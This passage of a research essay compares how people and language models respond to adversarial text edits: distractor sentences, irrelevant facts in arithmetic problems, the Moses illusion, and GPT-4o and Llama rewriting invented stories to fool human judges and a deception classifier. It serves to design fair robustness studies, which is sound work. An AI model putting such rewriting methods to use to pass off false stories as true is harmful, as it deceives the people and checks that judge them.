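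3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers separately correct the sentence. Three others then remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

The finished sentence goes at the end of the paragraph. The main attack, AddSent, tries every surviving version on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random without querying any model.

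Three crowdworkers answered each question by copying a phrase from the paragraph, and the human scores use the majority answer. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, up to 100. The models' AddOneSent score is the average of the sixteen scores that Jia and Liang list, and the success rates are calculated from the drops in score.

| Version | People: F1 | People: attack success rate | Sixteen models: average F1 | Sixteen models: attack success rate |
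|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6 | – | 75.4 | – |
| AddOneSent | 89.2 | 4% | 46.6 | 38% |
| AddSent | 79.5 | 14% | 36.4 | 52% |

Jia and Liang attribute much of people's 13.1-point drop under AddSent to ordinary mistakes. AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of a question, so one mistake on any version lowers the score. If groups of readers gave a wrong answer 7.4% of the time, independently and with no distractor, their chance of answering all five versions correctly would be 0.926⁵, or 68%. People's actual score was higher, partly because some questions had fewer than five versions.

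Jia and Liang also found that, among questions people answered correctly before the edit and wrongly after it, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence. For the four models they analysed most closely, the figure was 96.6%.

They therefore consider AddOneSent the fairer test and conclude from its 3.4-point drop that people are robust to these sentences. That is roughly right, but the sentences may still mislead people slightly. If people answered 1,000 questions, as the models did, a 3.4-point drop is larger than chance would normally produce (z is about 2.6). The procedure also favoured people. Taking the majority answer from three people hides the mistakes of a single distracted reader, and the crowdworkers who screened the sentences may have removed the ones most likely to mislead other crowdworkers.

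The screening seems to have kept the correct answers intact. Jia and Liang examined 100 distractors that had fooled one model and found only one that could be read as answering the question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which means nearly the same thing.

A third attack, AddAny, searches for any ten words that mislead the target model, and usually produces gibberish. It cut the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. Most of that drop was specific to the target model. When models were tested on gibberish tuned to another model, they scored between 45 and 61 in eleven of twelve pairings. People never saw these texts, because the search needs far too many answers from its target to run on a person.

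All sixteen models are long obsolete, but the human results suggest that a distractor sentence misleads at most a few percent of careful readers.

### Superfluous facts in arithmetic problems

Later work used arithmetic problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. Their dataset, GSM-IC, has 58,052 edited problems, of which they used 4,000. When it wrote out its reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the edited ones.

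The topic of the added sentence affected accuracy most. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. Mentioning someone connected with a person in the problem also lowered accuracy, from 76.6% to 68.3%. The size of the added number made less difference. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall accuracy to 77.8%.

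Shi and colleagues also report a much stricter measure, which gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version. The model scored 6%. This measure would be unfair to people for the same reason as AddSent's worst-of-five rule. With about 40 versions of each problem, someone who makes a mistake 1% of the time would get every version right for only 67% of the problems.

One of their printed examples shows how a distractor can go wrong. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. Jessica was 4 then, so he was 12, and he was 14 when Claire was born. The answer is still 24, but a reader who works this out may suspect a misprint and doubt the other numbers.

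Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote remarks that look more relevant and called the resulting dataset GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation". In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

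GPT-4o scored 94.9% on problems without irrelevant remarks and 63.1% on problems with them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate solutions from their training data rather than reason.

The number of distractors matters too. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present GSM-DC, a benchmark that controls both the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps. They generated each problem from a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. A program marks the quantities needed for the answer, then adds others that don't affect it. On five-step problems, as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15, the share of fully correct solutions fell from 43% to 19% for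 Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1.

These figures count a solution as wrong if any step is wrong. The accuracy of the final answers also fell but stayed relatively high, so the figures overstate how often distractors led to a wrong final answer. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as growing in proportion to a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems. That can't be true of the error rate for whole solutions, because it would nearly quadruple between 1 and 15 distractors, and it rose only from 57% to 81%.

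GSM-DC problems would need rewriting before people could attempt them. They consist of sentences such as "The number of each Arts Campus' T&T Supermarket equals 3", and the arithmetic is modulo 5, so 4 × 4 equals 1.

Results from newer models are mixed. In *CMATH* (2023), a test of Chinese school mathematics, two distractors lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by about 30%, while GPT-4 still used only the relevant facts. Yet in *BanglaMATH* (2025), two distractors lowered the accuracy of the much later Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20% on problems in Bangla. *GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added several kinds of realistic clutter to grade-school problems, which harmed open models such as LLaMA and Qwen more than closed models. Prompting models to tidy up the problem before solving it improved results by 2% to 12%.

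### When the remark might matter

These results show a fault in the models only if the added remarks are really irrelevant. People normally mention things because they matter. If someone asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five were undersized, a listener may wonder whether those five count.

Some GSM-NoOp problems encourage this more directly. In one, the question is how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The problem gives current prices, so the answer is $291. The model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. That is a mistake, but "assuming" usually introduces something the solver is supposed to use. *Llama See, Llama Do* points out that in other cases, added context can rightly settle what an ambiguous question means.

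In March 2026, researchers re-examined GSM-NoOp to test how much of the drop came from remarks like these. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their dataset, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 follow the published examples and write one irrelevant but plausible remark for each of 1,000 problems. They discarded the malformed remarks, which left 945. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then labelled each of these as irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.

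GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks (12.4%) truly irrelevant. One of these was that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change any count. A remark that failed the audit was that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change a points total.

The researchers gave the problems to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unaudited set, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. On the 117 audited problems, it fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The result was the same with the remarks that Opus had passed. The researchers concluded that the models had mostly made a reasonable guess that the remarks had a purpose.

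This is strong evidence that ambiguous remarks inflate the drop, but it doesn't show that distractors have no effect. If a model solves about 95% of 117 problems, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points, and somewhat more here because several problems came from the same template. Opus wrote the remarks, audited them and was tested on them. Its audit may also have removed remarks that were unambiguous but hard to ignore, since models may well label as ambiguous whatever tends to mislead models.

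The two auditors also agreed poorly. Their kappa was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Opus kept about 36% of the remarks, three times as many as GPT-5.5. If the kappa refers to the decision to keep or drop a remark, the two auditors agreed on about 73% of remarks, against 61% expected by chance. Because they kept such different shares, kappa could not have been higher than about 0.40. So they disagreed mainly about how strict to be, and Opus would have kept nearly everything that GPT-5.5 kept.

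The evidence is mixed on the charitable explanation, that models are merely unsure whether such remarks count. If that were so, solved examples that ignore the remark should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two small models eight such examples. Llama-3-8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. But in Shi and colleagues' study, a single solved example with a distractor raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.

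A human panel could settle much of this by solving all 945 problems, including the 828 that GPT-5.5 rejected. If people change their answers on the rejected problems about as often as the models do, the remarks are ambiguous and the models did nothing unusual. If people consistently ignore the remarks, the audit wrongly rejected model errors. Asking panel members why they used or ignored a remark would separate those who thought it relevant from those who misread the problem.

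### What superfluous information does to people

Psychologists have studied the same kind of edit for decades, mostly with schoolchildren. *Too anxious to control*, a study of mathematics anxiety, has a typical item: "Lisa has 2 marbles and 3 stickers. She gets 40 marbles." The question is how many marbles she has now, so the stickers don't matter.

*Task Characteristics Associated with Mathematical Word Problem-Solving Performance Among Elementary School-Aged Children* (Vessonen, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2024) combined 65 results from 10 studies. Irrelevant information lowered scores by 0.59 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.91). If scores follow a bell curve, an average child who gets problems with irrelevant information would rank at about the 28th percentile among children who get problems without it.

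The effect seems to continue beyond elementary school. *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems* (Muth, 1992) found that extraneous information made the answers of 140 eighth graders less accurate. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems difficult, explains that students believe they should use every number. This is a reasonable belief to form from textbooks whose problems include only the numbers needed. Similarly, Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models make errors because they were trained on problems that contain only the necessary information.

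Not every study finds the effect. In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, irrelevant numbers did not make problems significantly harder for 444 pupils in grades 3 to 6 (p = 0.42). Some null results are expected, because the true effect varied widely between the studies in the meta-analysis (standard deviation 0.47). The position of the irrelevant information may explain part of this variation. In *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, Wang (2016) tested 140 third and fifth graders at risk of mathematics difficulties and found that performance depended on where in the problem it appeared.

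The evidence on adults is more limited. *When does the story matter?* (Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues, 2021) followed up an earlier finding that people made more errors when an irrelevant number was tied to the story's main character. In two experiments, with 205 and 359 participants, the link to the character made no difference. Most errors occurred because people miscalculated or chose the wrong operation. But the experiments compared kinds of irrelevant content, so they don't show that adults ignore it.

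*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of research on probability problems, reports that irrelevant numbers did not hurt people's performance when the problem gave clear counts of cases. Unnecessary description did, especially for people less confident with numbers.

A researcher therefore can't assume that people ignore superfluous facts. They also can't compare an effect of 0.59 standard deviations in children with GPT-4o's 32-point drop, because the problems, scales and ages all differ.

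### Writing and auditing distractors

Suppose a problem reads "A shop sold 12 lamps on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. How many lamps did it sell on the two days?" The table shows three sentences that a researcher might add before the question.

| Added sentence | Type | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 27 |
| It also sold 4 chairs on Tuesday. | Relevant-looking | 27 |
| The owner's cousin has 4 pet rabbits. | Plainly irrelevant | 27 |
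| Customers later returned 4 of the lamps. | Ambiguous | 27 or 23 |

Each added sentence has seven words and contains the number 4. If the sentence about chairs lowers accuracy more than the one about rabbits, the cause is its resemblance to the rest of the problem, not the extra length. If both lower it equally, any interruption would probably have had the same effect. The sentence about returned lamps shows that even a small addition can make an item ambiguous. The shop did sell 27 lamps, but a shopkeeper adding up the week's sales might well subtract the returns.

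The same matching works for passages. The distractor in the bridge item, "The same engineers found no damage to the railway bridge downstream", has eleven words. A plainly irrelevant sentence that has the same length and also contains "no" is "The town library has no plans to charge readers for membership."

The studies above suggest these rules:

1. Make the distractor about a clearly different object, person or time, and check that it fits the other facts. Claire's father fails this check.
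2. Give it a sentence of its own. Words such as "but", "if" and "assuming" tie it to the question and suggest that it matters.
3. Write a plainly irrelevant counterpart with the same length and position, and the same number if there is one.
4. Work out beforehand which wrong answers the distractor would produce. Adding the chairs gives 31, while an answer of 26 is probably a slip in addition. This makes it possible to do for arithmetic what Jia and Liang did when they traced wrong answers to the added sentence.
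5. Vary the position from item to item. When Jia and Liang trained a model on their distractors, its score on edited paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it was only 39.2 when the distractor came first and used new fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence, and readers could pick up the same habit.
6. As with other edits, include some items in which the added sentence does change the answer.
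7. Choose one distractor per item before testing anyone. Keeping the worst of several counts ordinary slips as successes for the attack.
8. Ask the separate panel described earlier whether the added sentence gives good grounds for another answer. A model can sort the candidates beforehand, but not if it wrote them or will take the test.
9. Set ambiguous items aside as a separate group and give them to both people and models. Report how often each changes its answer, without counting the changes as errors.

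## Edits chosen to mislead people rather than models

TextFooler and similar attacks find edits by searching against a model. Even if people keep their answers on those edits, other small edits might still mislead them, because nobody searched for edits that mislead people.

Suppose an item has 50 valid edits. Five of them would mislead a model, five would mislead most readers, and the two sets are unrelated. An attack on the model tries edits until it finds one of the model's five. The chance that this edit also misleads most readers is 10%, so in the study's results the model always fails and people rarely do. If an attack could query readers in the same way, the results for the same item would be reversed.

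This objection limits what the existing studies show, but they are still useful to an organisation that has people check a model's answers. It needs to know whether an attack on the model would also mislead the checkers, and edits tuned to the model are the right ones for testing that. So far, TextFooler's substitutions have mostly failed to mislead people. How people do on edits chosen to mislead them is a separate question, and psychologists have known of one such edit since 1981.

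### A wrong name that people miss

Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although they know that in the Bible Noah took the animals. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson documented this effect, now called the Moses illusion. As Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) explain in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, participants knew in advance that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable, but still gave the answer to the undistorted question 52.3% of the time.

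*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) includes a table of early experiments, which shows that this figure is an average over only four distorted questions, each shown on a screen for five seconds. An article on the website Brewminate gives a rate of 80% for the Moses question alone, among people who later named Noah correctly. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to mark true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%.

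Replacing "Noah" with "Moses" changes the correct answer from "two" to "can't say", so people who answer "two" have missed a change that matters. When an edit is valid, overlooking the changed word can look like robustness. The readers who still rated a film review as negative after "dullest" became "neatest" may have recognized the bad substitution and discounted it, or they may not have noticed it.

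Carelessness explains only a little of the illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave participants 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always offered "can't say" as an option. Students fell for 49% of the distorted questions. An online sample also fell for about half, even after the researchers excluded questions on facts that a participant could not recall afterwards. In a third experiment, some students won or lost 30 cents on each question. They fell for an average of 8.1 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.6 for students with no money at stake.

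### What lets the wrong word pass

The wrong word has to be close in meaning to the right one. Hardly anyone accepts "Nixon" in place of "Noah". In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people missed 29% of closely related names and 16% of less related ones. Similar sound seems to matter less. People missed Erickson and Mattson's similar-sounding names 13.5% of the time on average, but nearly all of those misses came from one of the four items.

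Shafto and MacKay's *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people asked what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon usually accept the question, although the astronaut was Neil Armstrong. The paper attributes this to the names sounding alike. Büttner objects that the surname also fits the moon landing and that both Armstrongs were famous Americans.

The word's place in the sentence matters too. Brédart and Modolo found that people missed 9.2% of wrong names in sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", but 34.1% when the sentence opened with another detail, such as the number of animals. Baker and Wagner had people read short paragraphs and look for false information, such as a claim that doctors let blood with rats instead of leeches. People found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% in subordinate clauses. Büttner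 adds that people miss more errors when more details in the rest of the question fit the expected answer.

The usual explanation is that readers only roughly compare a sentence with what they know, and look more closely only if something seems wrong. Moses passes the rough check because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands about water. It is less likely that readers notice the error and politely overlook it. Reder and Kusbit told some people to ignore such errors and others to report them, and those told to ignore them were faster and more accurate. If people had already been noticing the errors, reporting them should have been at least as easy.

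Making readers more cautious can also make them less accurate on text without errors. *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2008) found that a hard-to-read font improved performance on a distorted question but worsened it on an undistorted one. A study that aims edits at people therefore needs unedited items as well, so that researchers don't mistake general suspicion for skill at finding errors.

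### How models answer such questions

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), Cai, Duan and colleagues asked two early chatbots questions of this kind, 1,000 times each. ChatGPT detected fewer errors when the wrong word was close in meaning, as when a question called the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat rather than a mouse. Vicuna, a smaller open model, did not show this pattern. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that early or smaller models often answered "Two" to the Moses question.

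More recent models can still accept a false premise. *HalluScore* (2026) describes models that answered part of a question without checking whether its premise made sense. One of its test questions is whether doctors recommend sunglasses "if the sun rises at sunset". People would notice a premise that absurd, as they notice "Nixon" in place of "Moses", so the result is little evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 miss a plausible wrong name. The Moses question wouldn't settle this either, because it is famous, and both the question and its explanation were probably in the models' training data. A fair comparison would put new questions to both people and models.

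### Lies rewritten for a particular judge

The Moses question changes the correct answer, but Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, aimed edits at people without changing it. They used true stories, written by people who had lived through the events, and invented ones, written by people who had read only a short summary of someone else's experience. An invented story is still invented after it is rewritten, so the correct answer doesn't depend on readers' opinions.

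In the second experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each invented story in two ways, one aimed at people and the other at a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. For the version aimed at people, GPT-4o was told that readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For the other version, it was given the ten words and phrases that most influenced the classifier, such as "ago" and "recent", and the classifier's current estimate of how likely the story was to be true. The 302 human judges rated each story's level of detail from 0 to 10, because earlier research had found that this separates true from invented stories better than asking people directly whether a story is true.

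The measure for people is

d = (average rating of true stories − average rating of invented stories) / standard deviation of the ratings

A d of zero means that the ratings do not separate true stories from invented ones.

| Invented stories | People: d | Classifier: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original (first experiment) | 0.30 | 64% |
| Rewritten to mislead people | −0.04 | 63% |
| Rewritten to mislead the classifier | 0.36 | 51% |

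Each kind of rewriting worked only on the judge it targeted. This supports the objection to drawing general conclusions from attacks aimed at models. If Kleinberg and colleagues had tested only the stories aimed at the classifier, people would have appeared unaffected by the rewriting.

Rewriting aimed at people reduced their accuracy to chance, but it was not far above chance to begin with. When the rewriting was aimed at the classifier, people rated a randomly chosen true story higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 61% of the time. When it was aimed at people, this fell to 50%. The gap between the average ratings shrank by 0.60 points, but 0.20 of that came from lower ratings of the true stories, which nobody had edited.

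The judges also rated how detailed the stories were, not how truthful. If the rewriting added detail, they were right to give higher ratings, and the mistake was in the rule that detailed stories are true. In the first experiment, other participants rated truthfulness directly. The invented stories scored 6.34 after the earlier GPT-4-turbo rewrote them to sound truthful, while the true stories scored 5.88. But the original invented stories had also scored slightly higher than the true ones, so the rewriting made only a modest difference.

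In October 2026, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues published *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, a preregistered experiment that compared people with Meta's language model Llama 3.3 as attackers. Each side produced 330 attack sequences. In each sequence, the attacker had up to ten attempts to make a classifier misjudge one story, and saw the classifier's confidence after every attempt. The researchers excluded inattentive participants, rewrites that were too short and the 70 human rewrites that other people had rated least faithful to the story. This left 223 human sequences and 278 by Llama.

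| Attacker | Invented stories passed off as true | True stories passed off as invented |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

The attackers targeted only the classifier, so these results don't show whether either could mislead human judges. Pfründer and colleagues leave attacks by people on people to future work. The results do show that the choice of attacker can matter a great deal, since a test using only Llama's rewrites of true stories would have made the classifier seem almost unbreakable.

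They also told Llama to paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. The classifier then labeled 35.4% of the invented stories as true, compared with 53.8% after Llama's first deliberate attempt at deception. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore came from the rewriting itself, which is another reason to include random edits in a study of readers.

### Items on which two models disagree

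Another way to choose items is to look for disagreement between models. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, built pairs of eight-word sentences for which two models disagreed about which was more likely to occur. They then asked 100 people which sentence they would be more likely to come across.

To build such a pair, a program starts from a natural sentence n and replaces words one at a time. It looks for the sentence s that solves

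minimise log p(s | model 1), subject to log p(s | model 2) ≥ log p(n | model 2)

The new sentence should be as improbable as possible under model 1, but at least as probable as the original under model 2. In one case, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". The program then swaps the models' roles to make the other sentence of the pair.

The search requires no human judgments, because when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and readers can decide which after the search ends. The method also distinguished the models efficiently. On randomly paired natural sentences, the nine models, all now very old, predicted people's choices about equally well, but the pairs chosen for disagreement revealed large differences. Even GPT-2, the best overall, rated some altered sentences at least as likely as natural ones that people clearly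 preferred.

The method treats the two models equally but favors people over models. Every pair contains a model's mistake, while people cannot be wrong because their choices define the right answer. A study of edited texts can make it possible for people to be wrong by using true-or-false items with independently established answers. When two models disagree on such an item, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on items chosen for disagreement is always 50%. The fair comparison is between readers and a third model that wasn't used to choose the items. Choosing items this way will still miss errors that all the models share, a limitation Golan and colleagues note in their own design.

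### Three sets of edits, given to both

A study can measure people's and models' weaknesses together if it chooses edits in three ways from the same pool:

1. Write ten candidate edits for each item. Include near-synonyms and distractor sentences, and also edits that exploit what the Moses research found, such as moving the deciding fact into a subordinate clause without changing it.
2. Have the separate panel remove invalid candidates before anyone chooses among them. Otherwise the edits that "mislead" the most pilot readers will tend to be those that changed the correct answer.
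3. For the first set, take the candidate that most lowers the target model's probability of the correct answer.
4. For the second set, show every candidate to pilot readers, with no reader seeing two versions of an item, and take the candidate that produces the most errors.
5. For the third set, draw a candidate at random.
6. Give all three sets and the originals to new readers, to the target model and to a second model that had no part in the choice.

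The edit that misleads the most pilot readers must be tested on new readers, because its pilot result is partly due to chance. If all ten candidate edits for an item mislead 10% of readers, and ten pilot readers see each one, the edit with the highest pilot rate will appear to mislead about 26% on average, even though it is no worse than the others.

Choosing from one pool also gives both searches the same options. A full attack such as TextFooler could supply a fourth set of edits, but it would make hundreds of queries per item, a far more thorough search than any pilot can provide.

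Invented results show how to read the outcome:

| How the edits were chosen | New readers: accuracy drop | Second model: accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| Against the target model | 3 points | 20 points |
| Against pilot readers | 15 points | 5 points |
| At random | 2 points | 4 points |

With only the top row, a researcher would conclude that people are far more robust than models. The middle row shows that people have weaknesses of their own. To measure how far edits chosen against a model carry over to people, let D be the new readers' accuracy drop on each set:

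carry-over to people = (D_model − D_random) / (D_people − D_random)

Here the ratio is (3 − 2) / (15 − 2), or about 8%, so edits chosen against the model cause little of the extra drop that edits chosen against people can cause. The same calculation for the second model, with the roles reversed, gives (5 − 4) / (20 − 4), or about 6%. If people and models shared the same weaknesses, both figures would be close to 100%. If the pilot fails to find edits that mislead new readers more than random ones do, the denominator is close to zero and the study should report only the drops.

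The Moses research suggests using a plausible wrong name for the separate group of edits that change the correct answer. A passage might state when the Leeds train leaves, while the edited question asks about the Leicester train and includes "can't say" among the answers. Researchers wouldn't need to check what readers already know, as they would with the Moses question, because the passage supplies the relevant fact.

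## Giving people and models the same task

Even when the items are valid, how a study presents them can determine whether people or models score higher. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions about pictures to people and 20 models. Thirteen of the models outscored people when people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 did when people read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. People's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 81.0%, while the models' answers were the same in both comparisons.

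### Who reads which version

A reader who has answered one version of the bridge item will remember it when another version appears, so nobody should read two versions of the same item. The simplest solution is to give each version to a different group. But if one group happens to contain better readers, the difference will look like an effect of the edit. Rotating the versions largely avoids this. Four items in four versions need four lists:

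| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | Original | Attack's substitutions | Random substitutions | Distractor sentence |
| List B | Attack's substitutions | Random substitutions | Distractor sentence | Original |
| List C | Random substitutions | Distractor sentence | Original | Attack's substitutions |
| List D | Distractor sentence | Original | Attack's substitutions | Random substitutions |

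Each reader gets one of four lists. Each list contains every item once and uses the four versions equally often. Across the four lists, every item appears in every version. A careless reader or a hard item therefore lowers the scores of all four versions about equally. With 40 items and 40 readers, ten per list, each version receives 400 answers, ten for each item.

Label swaps don't fit into this rotation because each reader should see the same kind of examples throughout. They need separate groups of readers, and those groups should be larger because differences between readers no longer cancel out.

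Kang and colleagues used a bigger rotation. They split 960 items into four groups and combined these with eight arrangements of the viewing conditions and three of picture size, making 96 different sessions. Their software assigned 100 online participants to sessions at random, so 12 sessions had no participants and 16 had two. Every item still received at least four answers in each viewing condition, but a smaller study should assign people to sessions in turn rather than at random.

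The order of the items should be random for each reader, because people can improve with practice. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports an experiment with patterns that look like television static, in which people's accuracy rose markedly over only eight trials.

Three-quarters of the texts on each list contain an edit, which may make readers suspicious or get them used to odd wording. Adding eight unedited filler items for every four test items would reduce the share of edited texts to a quarter, but each reader would have three times as much to read.

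### What readers know and which answers they can give

Warning participants about edits, as *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* does, makes them proofread the text instead of reading it normally. A neutral instruction, such as "Read the passage and decide whether the claim is true", keeps the task closer to ordinary reading. The researchers should explain the edits to participants afterwards.

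There is still a case for warning a separate group of readers that some texts have been altered. People who check texts for manipulation already know this, so results from unwarned readers may underestimate how well these checkers would do. If one group gets the warning, the model should also answer with and without it.

The available answers can matter more than the instruction. Zhou and Firestone used patterns that look meaningless but an image-recognition network confidently labels as familiar objects. One group of participants guessed which of 48 labels the network had chosen, while another chose from the same labels to answer "What is this?" The results were almost identical. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that both groups agreed with the network on about 10% of the patterns, compared with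 the 2% expected by chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then asked people to choose among four labels for each of ten patterns, so guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives also resembled the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the similar-looking alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

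People and models need the same answer options because the number of options affects accuracy. Kang and colleagues cut their questions to two options each. When they restored the original two to five options for some questions, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and models' by 18 to 26. Offering "can't tell" to readers but not to the model would also make their scores hard to compare.

### The answer first, suspicion last

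Readers should answer each item and then rate their confidence in that answer. Confidence ratings can show that an edit left people unsure even if it didn't change their answers. Researchers should ask whether any text looked altered only after the last item, because asking earlier would make readers look for edits in everything that follows. They can start with an open question about anything odd, then show a few texts again and ask which words seem out of place. On this second look, though, people may spot edits that they missed the first time.

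A model can also state its confidence, but it may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 open models on text versions of psychological tasks. The models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers distinguished them about as well as people's ratings did, so a study should record these probabilities too when a model provides them.

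The researcher also has to decide whether the claim comes before or after the passage. In Kang and colleagues' study, seeing the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 points when people could look at the picture without a time limit, but by only 1.8 points when it appeared for 80 milliseconds. With the bridge item, readers who know the claim first may scan for "damage" and stop at the sentence about the railway bridge. Showing the passage and claim together, in the same order as in the prompt, and leaving both on the screen until the reader answers would match the model's task most closely.

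### Unlimited time or a time limit

Letting people read without a time limit shows what they can do with a text, while setting a limit shows what they do when reading quickly, as someone might when working through a long queue of comments. Studies of altered pictures have tried both. The main ones are by Elsayed and colleagues, Zhou and Firestone, and Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023).

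| Experiment | People | Viewing time | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | Choose between two labels, such as cat and dog | More errors than with control pictures, by about 4 to 9 points |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, follow-up | About 50 | Unlimited | Choose between cat and dog | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with control pictures |
| Zhou and Firestone, first experiment | 200 | Unlimited | Choose between the network's label for a pattern and a random label | 74% chose the network's label (chance 50%) |
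| Veerabadran and colleagues, fourth experiment | 389 | Unlimited | Choose which of two altered pictures looks more like a named object | 52% of choices matched the networks' with the smallest alteration (chance 50%) |

Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures so that ten image-recognition networks would mislabel them, for example by calling a cat a dog. People saw each picture briefly, followed by flashes of visual noise that cut short further processing. The control pictures had the same alteration turned upside down, which kept its strength but changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures. People made more errors when the alteration was the right way up, so its strength alone could not explain the effect. Random word substitutions are the equivalent control in a study of texts. The table's estimate of 4 to 9 points comes from Veerabadran and colleagues,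 who describe what appears to be the same experiment.

Elsayed and colleagues also used pictures for which both answer choices were wrong, such as an airplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. People who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked the intended label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone also removed the correct answer when they showed people altered digits. Participants chose the network's wrong label on 16% of trials, compared with 11% expected by chance. Earlier research had found that people kept to the original digit when they were free to name it. Removing the correct answer can show which wrong answer an edit makes people more likely to choose, but not how often they would make that mistake if the correct answer were available.

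Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the altered pictures fooled people only when time was short, but their evidence was weak. They relied on how the pictures looked on inspection and on an email survey of 13 participants. In the later follow-up without a time limit, the error rate was still 4.6 points higher for the altered pictures than for the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that such strong alterations may partly hide the object. A study of texts should test unhurried readers rather than assume that they would not be fooled.

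In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used weaker alterations and left pairs of pictures on the screen until people chose. Participants might see two altered versions of the same omelette picture and choose the one that looked more like a cat. With so many participants, even choosing the intended picture 52% of the time was reliably above chance, but a network that wasn't used to make the alterations selected it 85.3% of the time. People who chose the more catlike omelette also didn't necessarily mistake either one for a cat. The equivalent for texts would be to ask which of two edited reviews sounds more negative. This could detect effects too small to change an answer, but it would need a separate group of readers because they would see two versions of the same item.

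People need far more than a fifteenth of a second to read a passage. Researchers can use a pilot study to choose a reasonable time limit, such as three-quarters of the median time people take to answer the original versions. The limit should increase with the number of words, or versions with an added sentence will be harder just because they are longer.

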